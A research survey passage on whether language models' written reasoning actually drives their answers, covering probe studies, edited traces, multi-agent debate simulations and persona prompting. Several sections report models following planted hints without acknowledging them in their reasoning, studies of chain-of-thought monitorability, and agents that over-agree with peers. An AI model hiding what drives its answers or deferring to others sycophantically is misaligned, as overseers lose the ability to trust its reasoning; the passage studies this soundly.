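Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found a similar pattern in two small reasoning models that had to decide whether to call a software tool. A probe could predict the decision before the first word of reasoning, with an AUC above 0.9. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. Shifting the activations had very uneven effects. At the strongest setting, the shift made GLM-Z1-9B call a tool in 79% of the cases on one benchmark where it had declined to, but prevented only 11% of the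 model's calls on another.

In one case, a user asked to hear "Baby Shark", but the only available tool could only set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally responded that it could not play music. With its activations shifted, it identified the same problem but then reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

A model's decision can't always be predicted early in its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) describes a model that had to decide whether to act or abstain. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, a probe still predicted the decision about as poorly as a classifier that used only the input text (0.64 to 0.68 against 0.631). At the end, the probe's score jumped to 0.976. A late probe may partly be detecting a conclusion that the model has just written down, but the flat early scores suggest that the model had not made this decision at the start.

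### Changing the reasoning

If the text decides the answer, changing the text should change the answer. It often does, though the change with the largest effect can be superficial. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) reports edits to the reasoning traces of four Qwen3 models on questions they had answered correctly. Replacing the right answer in the trace with an irrelevant title made 40 to 58% of the answers wrong, even though the models still had all the evidence. Deleting a step made only 5 to 11% wrong.

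Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows how this can mislead researchers. When he corrupted the last third of worked solutions to maths problems, the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model fell by 76 points. When he first removed the sentence that stated the answer, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Most of the original drop had come from that sentence rather than the calculations near it. Models with 7 billion parameters got almost every problem wrong when correct reasoning ended with a wrong stated answer. A 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong statement in 30% of cases, and a 32-billion-parameter model did so in about 1%.

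The smaller models' reliance on an explicit answer resembles GPT-2's tendency to count words. But Garcia found this reliance when the models read a finished solution. When they wrote their own, they settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. Copies of a model that exchange messages read each other's finished arguments, so a small model might adopt the answer at the end of a message and make little use of the argument for it.

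An answer that stays the same after the written reasoning is edited is also hard to interpret. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes models that reached the right answer despite an error planted in their reasoning, even after the researchers had hidden the question. The models could not have solved the problem again from the question, so they must have recovered the answer from the faulty reasoning. Some answers that seem independent of the written reasoning may therefore involve a correction the model did not write down.

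A model can give correct answers alongside written reasoning that makes no sense. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) trained models on synthetic maths problems after swapping the worked solutions between unrelated problems. The models still answered 82% of similar problems correctly, without ever writing a valid solution. They may have done useful work internally, but a reader could not tell from the text how they reached their answers.

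### Whether difficulty makes the reasoning matter

Many of the cases of early commitment involve questions that a model could answer without writing anything. This suggests, in reply to the sceptical findings, that written reasoning matters when the model cannot solve the problem without it. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues made this argument in 2025, distinguishing reasoning that justifies an answer the model has already reached from reasoning that carries out a computation. A model can do only a limited amount of computation when predicting a single token, so if a problem requires more, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them.

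Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They used science questions that each model could usually answer, and planted a wrong answer either openly or in code. A coded hint might be (X + D) mod 4, where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so their sum is 26. Dividing by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C.

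All eleven models followed the open hints more often than chance would explain, often without acknowledging it. GPT-5.5 followed a hint without acknowledging it 38 percentage points more often than it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. With coded hints, its gap fell to 5 points, and for most models the gap was close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many coded hints but almost always showed the calculation.

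This supports the reply, with two reservations. The experiment does not show whether a model was unable to decode the hint silently or was less willing to use it once it had written the calculation out. Also, a problem that one model has to work out in writing may be easy for another. Writing out the steps raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on coded hints with multi-digit multiplication by 44 to 56 points, but raised Claude Opus 4.8's by at most 12.

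The probe studies mostly support the same conclusion. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, reasoning helped most on logical deduction, the task where early probes did worst. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the probe's accuracy and the reader's rose over a trace. For DeepSeek-R1, the two rates differed by 0.417 on the recall questions and by only 0.012 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS-120B, with differences of 0.435 on the recall questions and 0.227 on GPQA.

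*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* gives the most direct comparison by difficulty. The table shows how often each model solved the original problems, and how often it carried an error through to a wrong answer after the researchers corrupted one step. All figures are percentages, and the models have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Model | School maths: solved / error carried through | Exam knowledge: solved / error carried through | Hard reasoning: solved / error carried through |
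|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 86.5 / 3.9 | 74.8 / 22.3 | 57.9 / 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 55.3 / 12.4 | 40.8 / 62.8 | 40.1 / 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 38.5 / 5.1 | 52.4 / 2.7 | 20.2 / 16.8 |

Each model carried errors through more often on problems it found harder. The type of edit differed between the sets, so the researchers also applied the same numerical edits to easy and hard arithmetic. Gemma carried the error through in 3.9% of easy cases and 64.5% of hard ones. When people checked a sample of the automatic labels, the rate for hard reasoning fell from 44% to 24%, still above the 15% for exam knowledge.

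Training also made a large difference. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a reasoning model, solved far fewer of the hard problems than Gemma, but it carried errors in its reasoning through to its final answer much less often.

These results are also hard to read as evidence of reasoning because a model that doesn't know an answer may accept whatever the text asserts. Among the exam subjects, Gemma carried through the most errors, 53.7%, on global facts, where questions don't usually need a long computation. Difficulty can increase reliance on written reasoning either because the model needs the text to work out the answer or because it doesn't know enough to reject what the text says. An experiment that only counts changed answers can't distinguish these two causes.

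Scalena and colleagues also found that the position of the commitment boundary depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. This conflicts less with the other results than it seems, because the study excluded problems that a model could already answer without reasoning. On the remaining problems, the reasoning affected the answer, but the models kept writing after it had done so. Some of the text is therefore more likely to decide the answer when a problem is harder, but any particular passage may still have no effect, especially a recheck near the end.

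### When the conclusion comes before the dialogue

These experiments used questions with a correct answer or a clear choice of action, so their percentages don't directly apply to a decision about a washing machine. Still, they suggest that the model could realistically settle on "repair" before the owner has spoken. The engineer's objection would then look like deliberation without changing the answer, like the rechecking in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. The model might even make its reasons fit the answer, as one did when it described Messi as a basketball player. The worn bearings could still be worth checking, but they may not be why the model made its recommendation.

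When DeepSeek-R1 backtracked without being told to, that was some evidence that its answer was in doubt. If the prompt tells a simulated engineer to object, the engineer will object whether or not the answer is in doubt, so the objection is much weaker evidence.

The exchange can still be useful when the model leans toward an answer early. People often lean one way before they deliberate, and the models in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* gave up many of their initial answers when they read reasoning for the other side. To find out whether a given dialogue could change the model's answer, a researcher can stop it after each turn and ask for an answer, which reveals more than comparing only the first answer with the last. If the answer never changes, the researcher can alter the engineer's objection. The new turn should contain a serious reason, such as a fire risk, but no verdict,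 since a small model might just copy it.

The order of the turns may matter too. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, an error a quarter of the way through the reasoning led Gemma to a wrong answer in 33.5% of cases, compared with 22.5% for an error three quarters of the way through. Part of the difference arose because a late error has fewer steps left to affect. If objections work similarly, the engineer should speak before the owner has argued for the repair, and preferably before anyone has recommended it.

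## One model playing every participant in a debate

A model can also play several participants with separate contexts, so that each reads different arguments. Betz did this with GPT-2 in a 2021 simulation, which is the basis for the claim that a language model can mimic a deliberation. Twenty agents discussed whether to legalize drugs, and GPT-2 wrote and scored the text for all of them. The agents had no personalities or assigned positions and differed only in the posts they had read.

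Older computer models of debate represent arguments as numbers. Some predict that a group will split into camps if its members prefer arguments that confirm their opinions, or prefer to listen to people who share them. Betz wanted to check whether this still happens when the agents exchange arguments in English.

### How the simulation works

The simulation starts from 660 short posts from Kialo, a website where people list arguments for and against a claim. Of these, 442 support legalization. Betz added an explicit verdict to half the posts, such as a sentence calling legalization a good idea. Each agent's perspective consists of the eight posts it holds at a time.

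A run lasts 150 steps. At each step, the software goes through these stages for every agent:

1. It determines the agent's peers, whose posts the agent may adopt.
2. It removes one or two posts from the perspective at random, with odds that depend on how long the agent has held them. If the agent wrote a post in the previous step, the software adds that post, then fills any remaining places from the peers' perspectives.
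3. With a probability of 0.2, GPT-2 reads the eight posts and writes a new one for the agent.
4. The software calculates the agent's opinion.

Agents choose new posts by one of four rules. In the baseline, an agent adopts random posts from anyone. Under bounded confidence, it adopts random posts only from agents whose opinions are within 0.04 of its own. Under confirmation bias, it prefers posts that strengthen its current opinion. Under homophily, it favours peers with similar opinions, regardless of what is in their posts. The chance of choosing a peer is proportional to (1 − d)⁵⁰, where d is the difference between the two opinions, so an agent is about 70 times as likely to choose a peer whose opinion differs by 0.02 as one whose opinion differs by 0.1.

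When GPT-2 writes a post, its prompt contains the eight posts, the sentence "I more or less agree with what my peers are saying here", and a lead-in to one further thought. To calculate an opinion, the software keeps the same sentence but follows it with a lead-in to a conclusion. It then measures the perplexity of fixed claims on each side, such as "All drugs should be legal" and "Drugs should be illegal", and averages the results for each side:

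opinion = perplexity(con) / (perplexity(pro) + perplexity(con))

The opinion lies between 0 and 1, and a higher number means that GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the claims for legalization relative to those against it. Suppose that two pro claims have perplexities of 10 and 14, and two con claims have 16 and 20 (all invented). The averages are 12 and 18, so the opinion is 18 / (12 + 18) = 0.60. If a new post brings both averages to 15, the opinion falls to 0.50. An opinion of 0.50 isn't necessarily neutral, because the formula does not correct for wording that makes some claims more probable regardless of what the agent has read.

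### How agent 8's opinion changed

Betz follows one agent through part of a run that used bounded confidence and the more adventurous of two sampling settings. Agent 8's opinion was 0.8 early in the run and 0.64 at step 17, when six of its eight posts supported legalization and none clearly opposed it. Two steps later, its opinion was 0.49.

| Step | Opinion | Posts that left | Posts that arrived |
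|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.54 | Addiction treatment is expensive, and all drugs should be legal; sales should be limited to adults | Legalization will lead to violent crime; most federal prisoners are serving time for nonviolent drug crimes |
| 19 | 0.49 | Legalizing date-rape drugs could raise awareness; people should be free to take what they like | Cocaine is addictive, and legalization is a bad idea; it is easy to overdose |

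Betz thought the fall in the agent's opinion made sense, because four posts were now against legalization and they were the last four in the prompt, where they could "overwrite" the earlier arguments.

This is plausible, but some details fit it poorly. GPT-2 generated agent 8's own post about violent crime from a prompt containing six arguments for legalization and a statement that the agent more or less agreed with them. Nothing in the agent's perspective had opposed legalization, so the turning point may owe more to random sampling than to a reason the agent had come across. The post about prisoners could just as well support legalization, as Betz acknowledges. At step 19, the software randomly removed two clear arguments for legalization that no post had answered.

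The post about addiction treatment ended with "I believe all drugs should be legal", which nearly repeats one of Betz's example claims for the pro side. Removing it could lower the agent's opinion even if GPT-2 was only matching words.

### Results of the 12 scenarios

Betz combined the four rules with three kinds of agent and ran each of the 12 scenarios 150 times. Passive agents only pass on the posts from Kialo. Narrow agents also write posts, using GPT-2 at a temperature of 1.0 and sampling only from the most probable tokens that together make up 50% of the probability. Creative agents do the same at a temperature of 1.4 and a limit of 95%, which makes their posts much less predictable.

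Under the baseline rule for choosing posts, only 6% of passive agents ended up in a cluster (a group of at least three whose opinions stayed close together). With homophily, more than 70% did, and the average run had 1.65 clusters. These results broadly agreed with the older models.

Once the agents wrote their own posts, the sampling settings mattered far more than the rule. More than 70% of the debates among narrow agents reached full consensus, with over 90% of the agents in a single cluster, compared with fewer than 2% of the debates among creative agents. Betz suggests that writing creates a feedback loop, in which agents write posts that fit their own perspectives, and those posts spread to their peers and make the peers' perspectives more alike. Creative agents would interrupt the loop by writing posts that go against the group's opinion.

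### The inside-out argument

Betz concludes that GPT-2 has "minimal argumentative capabilities" and responds to reasons sensibly, because the simulation's success would otherwise be a miracle ("quite miraculous and unexplainable" in the published version). The inside-out reading, in which the whole debate is one agent thinking a topic through, builds on this conclusion.

That reading is a fair description of the computation, since a single copy of GPT-2 that read the 20 perspectives in turn could do everything that 20 copies do. But someone who looks at a question from 20 angles normally tries to bring them together, and the simulation has no such step. No agent reads more than eight posts at once, and each run ends with 20 opinions. Betz acknowledges that the agents violate the requirement to base a belief on all the available evidence. The initial variety of arguments also came from the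 people who wrote on Kialo, so it doesn't show that GPT-2 could have come up with those arguments alone.

The miracle argument fails if something simpler could have produced the same results. An agent's opinion is computed from the posts in its prompt, so it will tend to move when the posts change. For the movement to look reasonable, GPT-2 only has to assign a claim a higher probability after text that uses similar words or states the same verdict. In *Thinking Aloud*, which Betz co-wrote, GPT-2 favoured whichever answer appeared most often in the text. Betz cites that study as consistent with sensible self-talk, but its results also support the simpler explanation.

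The consensus among narrow agents may also have a simple cause. Every prompt describes the agent as more or less agreeing with its peers, and narrow sampling favours the most predictable continuation. Twenty copies of GPT-2 might therefore have written similar posts without seeing one another's. The simulation had no control in which each participant sees only its own earlier turns (a sealed monologue), so the effect of the exchange is unknown.

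The influence of the sampling settings is weaker evidence against Betz, because the settings affect which arguments the agents produce, and unusual arguments may make agreement less likely among people too. Still, agents that drew on the same 660 posts and followed the same rules mostly agreed under one setting and almost never agreed under the other, so the outcome cannot have depended mainly on the reasons available at the start.

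The case of agent 8 can't settle the question, because Betz interpreted it by hand and presents it as an illustration, not a representative example. Later research on multi-agent debate usually checks whether the debates led to better conclusions, but Betz couldn't, since drug legalization has no agreed correct answer.

The results with passive agents count in Betz's favour, because they probably wouldn't have matched the older models unless GPT-2 had usually detected which side a post was on. But recognizing an argument's side requires less than weighing the argument. Betz proposes an extension that could test whether GPT-2 does both, which is to insert chosen posts into a running debate. If a post without a verdict moved opinions according to how good its argument was, word matching would no longer be a sufficient explanation.

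### Simulated partisans and the model's own view

The agents in this simulation had no side to defend. When researchers began assigning sides, they found that the model's own leaning could shift participants away from their assigned positions. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*. They had GPT-3.5 play Republicans and Democrats who debated gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. The model first wrote life stories for 40 agents from each party, including their views on these topics. A third, "default" agent was told only "You are an American", and the researchers used its answers to measure the model's own leaning.

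After every round, each agent rated the seriousness of the problem from 0 to 10. The ratings were not added to the conversation, so the agents could not react to them. Averaged over 40 debates per topic, the default agent's rating hardly changed, while the partisans' ratings moved towards it. On every topic except immigration, the default agent's rating was closer to the Democrat's, and the Republican's rating moved the most.

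The partisans drifted in the same direction when the default agent was absent, so giving in to that agent does not fully explain the drift. Even two Republican agents became more moderate when they talked only to each other. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in England, in which groups of like-minded voters became more polarized.

The researchers then had Mistral 7B answer 100 questions as a partisan, 20 times each, and trained it on the 2,000 answers. When they trained it on a Republican's answers and repeated the debates with the same life stories, all the agents, including the Democrats, moved towards Republican positions. This is stronger evidence than the original drift, because only the model's weights had changed.

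*Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) describes a similar asymmetry in several models, including Llama and Gemma. Republican agents gradually shifted towards neutral ones, while Democrat and neutral agents stayed about where they were.

However, a model's apparent view may be a tendency to agree. In *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) simulated discussions among 140 copies of Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B about the Ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same once every part has been replaced. In some runs the copies discussed the statement that the ship is the same, and in others the statement that it is different. When the initial opinions were spread evenly from strong disagreement to strong agreement, the population came to agree with whichever statement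 it was given.

The two models reached this result in different ways. Mistral's agents readily moved towards a speaker who agreed with the statement but seldom towards one who disagreed, while Llama's moved towards nearly anyone. Agreement with a single statement is therefore a poor measure of what a model favours. A researcher should also test the opposite wording before concluding that a debate has drifted towards the model's view.

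### Whether newer models can hold opposed positions

More recent models show the same pull, though it varies considerably. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) formed groups from copies of a single model (GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5). They gave each copy a yes-or-no position on a moral dilemma or news topic, along with some of the relevant facts. The copies' positions converged over three rounds of discussion. The final majority matched the model's answer when asked directly in 59 to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the type of question and who could read whose messages. If yes and no were equally common, chance would give about 50%. The model's initial view therefore seems to influence the result without determining it.

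In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of agents debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one agent supporting and the other opposing. When both agents were copies of the same model, numerical representations of their final replies, with differences between topics removed, ended up in a region characteristic of that model. These regions also appeared when the agents had no assigned sides, so the roles alone don't explain them.

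How much the copies opposed each other depended on the model. A second language model rated every turn for agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Copies of Nvidia's Nemotron averaged 0.84, even though they were supposed to take opposite sides, while copies of Grok 4.1 averaged 0.12. In debates between different models, Ko and Geiping also asked the agents for their positions after each turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents on both sides tended to become more neutral, and some GPT agents on the opposing side became more supportive, while Grok kept a strong position throughout.

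A model can also fail to adopt its assigned side in the first place, rather than drift from it during the debate. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), models from six families played several personas who proposed and debated a constitution. One persona, the Hegemon, was meant to be an adversary. In two of the families, the Hegemon agreed with everyone. Its written proposals were indistinguishable from cooperative ones before the debate began, so pressure from the discussion can't explain the similarity.

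A model may also keep to a side but argue it less well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. If one model writes both cases, it may write a weaker one for the side it disagrees with, and a reader could then mistake the model's preference for a result of the debate.

Copies of a model may have little to debate when researchers don't assign them sides. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, used 50 survey questions about political and social issues with no correct answer. Copies of GPT-5.6 Terra first answered independently, then debated in pairs. They strongly agreed with 87% of the messages they received. Telling them to stress-test each position and avoid easy agreement reduced this to 17%, but most of the other replies still leaned towards agreement, and only 12% leaned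 towards disagreement. With the same instruction, pairs drawn from three developers' models leaned towards disagreement in 44% of replies.

Critical replies rarely led to a new answer. The copies of Terra switched options in about 4% of the turns that Qian sampled. Across all the groups, including those with different models, the final choice matched the first in 92 to 97% of comparisons. But a copy of Terra always switched when it strongly agreed with a reply that had leaned against its own previous message. Such agreement was more than politeness, but the agent produced it together with the new choice, so this does not show that one caused the other.

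These stable answers are compatible with the drift that Wan and colleagues found, because the debates started differently. Qian's agents began with answers they had chosen themselves and mostly kept them. The agents in *The Deliberative Illusion* began with assigned positions, and the groups often returned to the answer the model would have chosen. In both cases, the debate tended to end near the model's own view. Comparing only the opening and final positions could therefore give the impression that only the second debate had changed minds.

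Agents can also change their answers without any debate. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested five GPT-4o agents on exam questions about which they had disagreed. In 37% of cases, an agent changed its answer after reflecting again with no information about the others. Of the answers that stayed the same after this reflection, 29% changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw the peers' choices without their reasons. An agent that switches during a debate may therefore have responded to an argument or to the number of agents on the other side, or it may have switched without being influenced by the others at all.

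### Convergence compared with human groups

People's opinions also move closer together when they talk, so some convergence is to be expected. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) measured this convergence among 2,788 people in the United States, who held discussions in groups of four. Each participant talked to the other three in turn, and privately rated a statement on a six-point scale before and after. Language models then played the same people, using their demographic details, initial opinions and reasons.

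Within the human groups, the standard deviation of the private ratings fell by 0.10 on average. In the groups played by Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 0.34. Like people, the simulated participants moved towards the opinion of the person they were talking to, but they moved too far. One human participant who distrusted mainstream news organizations started with the lowest possible rating and still called them very biased in the last round. The simulated counterpart said it had changed its mind and finished with the highest rating. After Chuang and colleagues trained the model on what people had written in other groups, the standard deviation fell by only 0.06.

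Participants' positions also stayed much more diverse when Wan and colleagues instructed agents to be stubborn. But an agent that keeps its position because it was told to isn't necessarily weighing what the others write, and neither is one that gives in at once.

Stubbornness also did little to keep the facts in the discussion. With ordinary instructions, the agents no longer mentioned between 22 and 72% of their group's important starting facts by the third round. Some of this loss could be harmless, since a speaker may reasonably leave out something that everyone has already read. But writing several rounds does not by itself explain all of it. On the news topics, GPT-4.1 agents lost 19% of the important facts when they wrote three rounds without reading one another, and 68% when everyone could read everything. The facts that remained were also more general than those that disappeared.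 In the washing machine example, a stubborn engineer might still argue against the repair after three rounds but no longer mention the worn bearings.

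## Assigning several viewpoints within one prompt

In a debate between copies of a model, each copy has its own context. Asking for all the viewpoints in one prompt is simpler, as in the washing machine example, where the model wrote in turn as the owner and the engineer. Researchers published several similar methods in 2023 and 2024, in which a viewpoint could be a person with a profession, a separately prompted attempt, or one way of doing a calculation.

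### Solo Performance Prompting

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, introduced Solo Performance Prompting. GPT-4 picks a cast of personas for each task and writes their entire discussion in one response:

1. The model lists the participants it needs. The leader is always "AI Assistant".
2. Writing as each of the others, it offers knowledge or advice.
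3. As the assistant, it drafts a solution.
4. As the others, it criticises the draft and suggests changes.
5. As the assistant, it revises the draft. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until every participant is satisfied.

The prompt demonstrates these steps with two examples the researchers wrote by hand. In one, a poet, a computer scientist and a ten-year-old child help with a poem that explains quantum computers. The child doesn't know what "perplex" means, so the assistant rewrites the line with "confuse". The revision clearly responds to the objection, but the researchers wrote both, so the example only shows what the model should imitate.

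Wang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In Trivia Creative Writing, the model writes a story that must include the answers to 5 or 10 trivia questions, and the score is the share of correct answers in the story. In Codenames Collaborative, the model gives a one-word hint for a few words on a list, then must use the hint to pick out those words in a separate response. In Logic Grid Puzzle, the model must work out which house someone lives in from clues about the residents.

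The baselines were a direct request, chain-of-thought prompting (asking for a plan or steps first) and Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer without personas. The researchers also tried two variants of their method. One allowed only the personas "AI Assistant" and "Expert", and the other had the model write a profile of each persona. The table gives GPT-4's average scores as percentages.

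| Method | Trivia, 5 questions | Trivia, 10 questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Chain of thought | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
| Self-Refine | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Solo Performance Prompting | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |
| – with fixed personas | 72.9 | 75.9 | 38.1 | 64.3 |
| – with persona profiles | 79.1 | 83.0 | 76.7 | 64.8 |

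Personas chosen for the task did better than fixed ones on every test, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that specific personas matter. But each score is the average of two runs, one with and one without a system message, a general instruction that called the model an AI assistant. With the message, the fixed-persona version often stopped before reaching an answer, as if someone else were meant to reply. It did so in 37 of 50 Codenames games. Without the message, it scored 79.6% on trivia with five questions, almost the same as the full method's 79.8%. It was still about 3 to 10 points behind on the other tests, although some of those runs also stopped early.

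The system message also affected the comparison with simpler prompts. The direct request slightly outscored Solo Performance Prompting on Codenames without the message (76.3% against 75.5%), and chain-of-thought prompting outscored Solo Performance Prompting on the logic puzzles when the message was included (69.5% against 66.3%).

The gains on trivia may have come from the discussion letting the model answer the questions one by one before starting the story, rather than from the personas. The chain-of-thought prompt asked only for a plan, which need not contain the answers. A closer comparison would have a single speaker answer the questions, then draft and check the story. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much a persona adds to a model's knowledge of a field.

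Weaker models of the time, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, did not benefit. Llama 2 tended to list the participants and then stop. The researchers compare this to child development, in which role-playing starts at the age of two or three. They also offer a plainer explanation, that the method requires a model that can follow long instructions.

### Turning disagreements into a checklist

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) found in *Self-Contrast* that GPT-3.5 was poor at criticising its own work. When it reviewed its solutions to school maths problems, it corrected 48 wrong answers, made 52 right ones wrong and left 269 wrong ones uncorrected. In nearly all the uncorrected cases, it either insisted that the solution was fine or found a different fault each time. The researchers reasoned that a model might find it easier to say where two solutions differ than to judge whether one is right.

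In Self-Contrast, the model first writes several prompts for the problem, usually four, each with its own role, personality or style of thinking. It answers each prompt separately. Software then groups similar answers and keeps one from each group. The model compares these answers in pairs, stating whether they differ, where and why, and turns the differences into a checklist. It then uses the checklist to revise the answers until they agree. In one example, the model translated a Chinese sentence about a cancelled plan. It described the plan as "shot to death" when translating literally and "axed" when translating more freely. The resulting checklist included an instruction to look for metaphors.

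The method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 76.6% to 84.4% on the school maths problems and from 79.8% to 89.0% on a set of simpler word problems. A majority vote among eight ordinary attempts, which used about as many calls to the model, reached 83.5% on the school maths problems and 84.6% on the simpler ones. The method beat voting by 0.9 points on the first set and 4.4 on the second. GPT-4 had less room to improve and went from 93.9% to 95.4% on the school maths problems.

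Zhang and colleagues also replaced the specially written prompts with repeated sampling from an ordinary prompt, keeping the comparison and the checklist. Accuracy on the school maths problems then reached at most 81.8%, so about two thirds of the 7.8-point gain did not depend on assigned perspectives, though the rest apparently did. The repeated samples were sometimes so alike that there was little to compare. Leaving out the checklist lowered maths accuracy by 3.5 points, even though the model was still given the differences between its answers.

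A smaller experiment used 200 problems with solutions prepared in advance. When GPT-3.5 reconsidered one wrong solution, it got 70.1% of the problems right. With two wrong solutions, it got 70.9% right when their errors were similar and 75.5% when their errors were different. This is unusually direct evidence that a second perspective helps because its content differs from the first. A new role that leads to the same mistake would presumably add almost nothing, and one model writing every role may well repeat its mistakes.

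### Considering every option or method

*DiPT* (Just, Dabas and colleagues, 2024), short for diversified perspective-taking, doesn't assign characters. For a multiple-choice question, the prompt tells the model to "explain if it is possible or not" for each option before choosing. For an open question, it tells the model to list several solution methods, work through each one, and then give a final answer.

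In one of their examples, a film reviewer writes that the battles children stage with plastic army men were more exciting and "almost certainly made more sense". GPT-4 called the sentence positive, perhaps because of words like "exciting", but corrected itself when it had to consider that the review might be negative. The other perspective here is the opposite answer, and considering it drew attention to the unfavourable comparison.

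Adding DiPT to chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy on seven benchmarks. The gains ranged from 2 points on competition maths (88% to 90%) to 8 points on judging the sentiment of film reviews (83% to 91%). On graduate-level science questions, one DiPT response scored 60%, the same as a vote among five chain-of-thought responses. DiPT also made the model less sensitive to changes in wording. Automatically paraphrasing the questions in one reading test lowered accuracy by 9 points with chain of thought alone and by 2 points with DiPT.

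The methods in a DiPT response share one context, so they are not independent. Just and colleagues found that response time grew less than proportionally with the number of methods requested, and they suggest that an early method can steer later ones towards an answer, right or wrong. This would fit *Contextual Drag*, where models imitated drafts already in their context.

### The same sum under each method

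Another example in *DiPT* asks for the sum of all whole numbers x with −27 ≤ x < 27. Since 27 is excluded, every number cancels out except −27, which is the answer. The response under DiPT is from the paper. The other two are invented to show how those methods could handle the problem.

| Method | What counts as a perspective | How it handles the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Solo Performance Prompting | A participant in a discussion | The assistant drafts 0, because positive and negative numbers cancel. The maths expert objects that −27 has no partner. The assistant revises the answer to −27. |
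| Self-Contrast | A separately prompted attempt | A quick thinker answers 0 and a careful one answers −27. The model notices that they treat the upper limit differently and adds "check which endpoints are included" to its checklist. Both answers become −27. |
| DiPT | A solution method | A formula for evenly spaced numbers gives −27.5. Cancelling opposites and adding directly both give −27. The model answers −27. |

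In the DiPT response, the model counted 55 numbers when there are 54, so the formula gave −27.5. Yet the condensed version printed in the paper ends with the claim that all three methods agree on −27. The error did not affect the final answer, but the model did not address it. Self-Contrast has a separate step for finding such disagreements, and Solo Performance Prompting relies on one of its participants to notice them.

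The expert in the first row helps by pointing out that −27 has no partner. Anyone could have made that objection, and a maths expert who approved the draft would have left the answer at 0.

### Whether a persona makes a model more accurate

Solo Performance Prompting combines personas with advice, criticism and revision, so its scores don't isolate the effect of the personas. A cleaner test is to ask a model the same question with and without a persona. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, did this with 162 personas, including family roles such as "mother" and 112 occupations. They tested nine models from four families on 2,410 multiple-choice exam questions, with prompts such as "You are a lawyer" or "You are talking to a lawyer".

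No persona gave a statistically significant improvement over having none, and some lowered accuracy. Matching the persona to the subject made a difference of only about 0.4 percentage points. Picking the best persona for each question after seeing the results would have made accuracy much higher. But with 162 tries per question, some persona will often give the right answer by chance, and the researchers' methods for choosing one in advance did little better than random selection.

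The study covered only multiple-choice questions and open-weight models. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested six models on more kinds of task. On the exam questions in MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. But longer personas did better on some writing and formatting tasks. The researchers suggest, roughly, that a persona may shift a model's focus toward how it should write and away from recall.

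More recent commercial models don't show a clear gain in accuracy either. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared requests in which real users had given a model a role with the same requests without the role. When a language model rated the responses for factual correctness, the role raised GPT-5.4's score by 4.5 percentage points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 4.6. The direction of the effect sometimes changed when other language models did the rating, so these figures are weak evidence.

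### Criticism, extra text and the content of a role

Some of the apparent benefit of a persona may come from giving the model more text to read before it answers. Hu, Rostami and Thomason tested two models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. Every persona improved these models' scores on reasoning, coding and science questions, and an expert in the subject helped no more than a randomly chosen persona. The researchers attribute the gain to the longer context, which seems to have prompted the kind of reasoning the models had learned in training. With an ordinary instruction-tuned model, a matching expert usually beat a random persona, though most personas lowered the overall score.

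Criticism can help or harm even without personas. Self-Refine used none, and its one round of feedback and revision lowered GPT-4's score on Codenames from 75.2% to 64.6%, apparently because the model kept changing answers that were already good. A critic therefore needs a way to tell real faults from imaginary ones.

In *Trustworthy AI Through Dual-Role Reasoning*, Li-Chen, Lobo-Santos and colleagues (2025) had a model draft an answer as an assistant and then examine it as an evaluator, all in a single response. The evaluator had a list of legal, ethical or psychological principles, depending on the version. A control kept the change of role and the review but left out the principles. Across six models, the versions with principles reduced the success rate of adversarial prompts by 15 to 25 percentage points relative to the control.

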